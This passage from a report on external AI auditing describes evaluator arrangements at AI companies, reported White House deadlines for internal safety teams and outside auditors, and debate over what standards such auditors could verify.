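| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR's funders, apart from free use of models | Either side | The public, after redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each | METR, at least, takes no payment | Either side | The public, after redactions and possible delays |

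### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. It had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the six companies accepted in early December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
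- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The plan resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in combining internal controls, outside auditors and independent directors. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's task force, used to head the agency that enforces the Act. But under the plan's deadlines, the independent directors do not have to choose the auditor and the auditor does not have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm. The commitments also remain voluntary, as Stan points out.

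It is also unclear what standard the auditors would hold the companies to. A financial auditor has accounting rules, and an auditor in Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather evaluators investigated open questions and published as much of their evidence as they can, because outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones.

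This is a good argument against a bare verdict of "safe" from an auditor whose evidence nobody else can see. It applies less to narrower promises. An auditor can already use access logs that the managers under review did not write to determine whether two people approved each request for a model's weights, or whether a monitoring system covered every training run.
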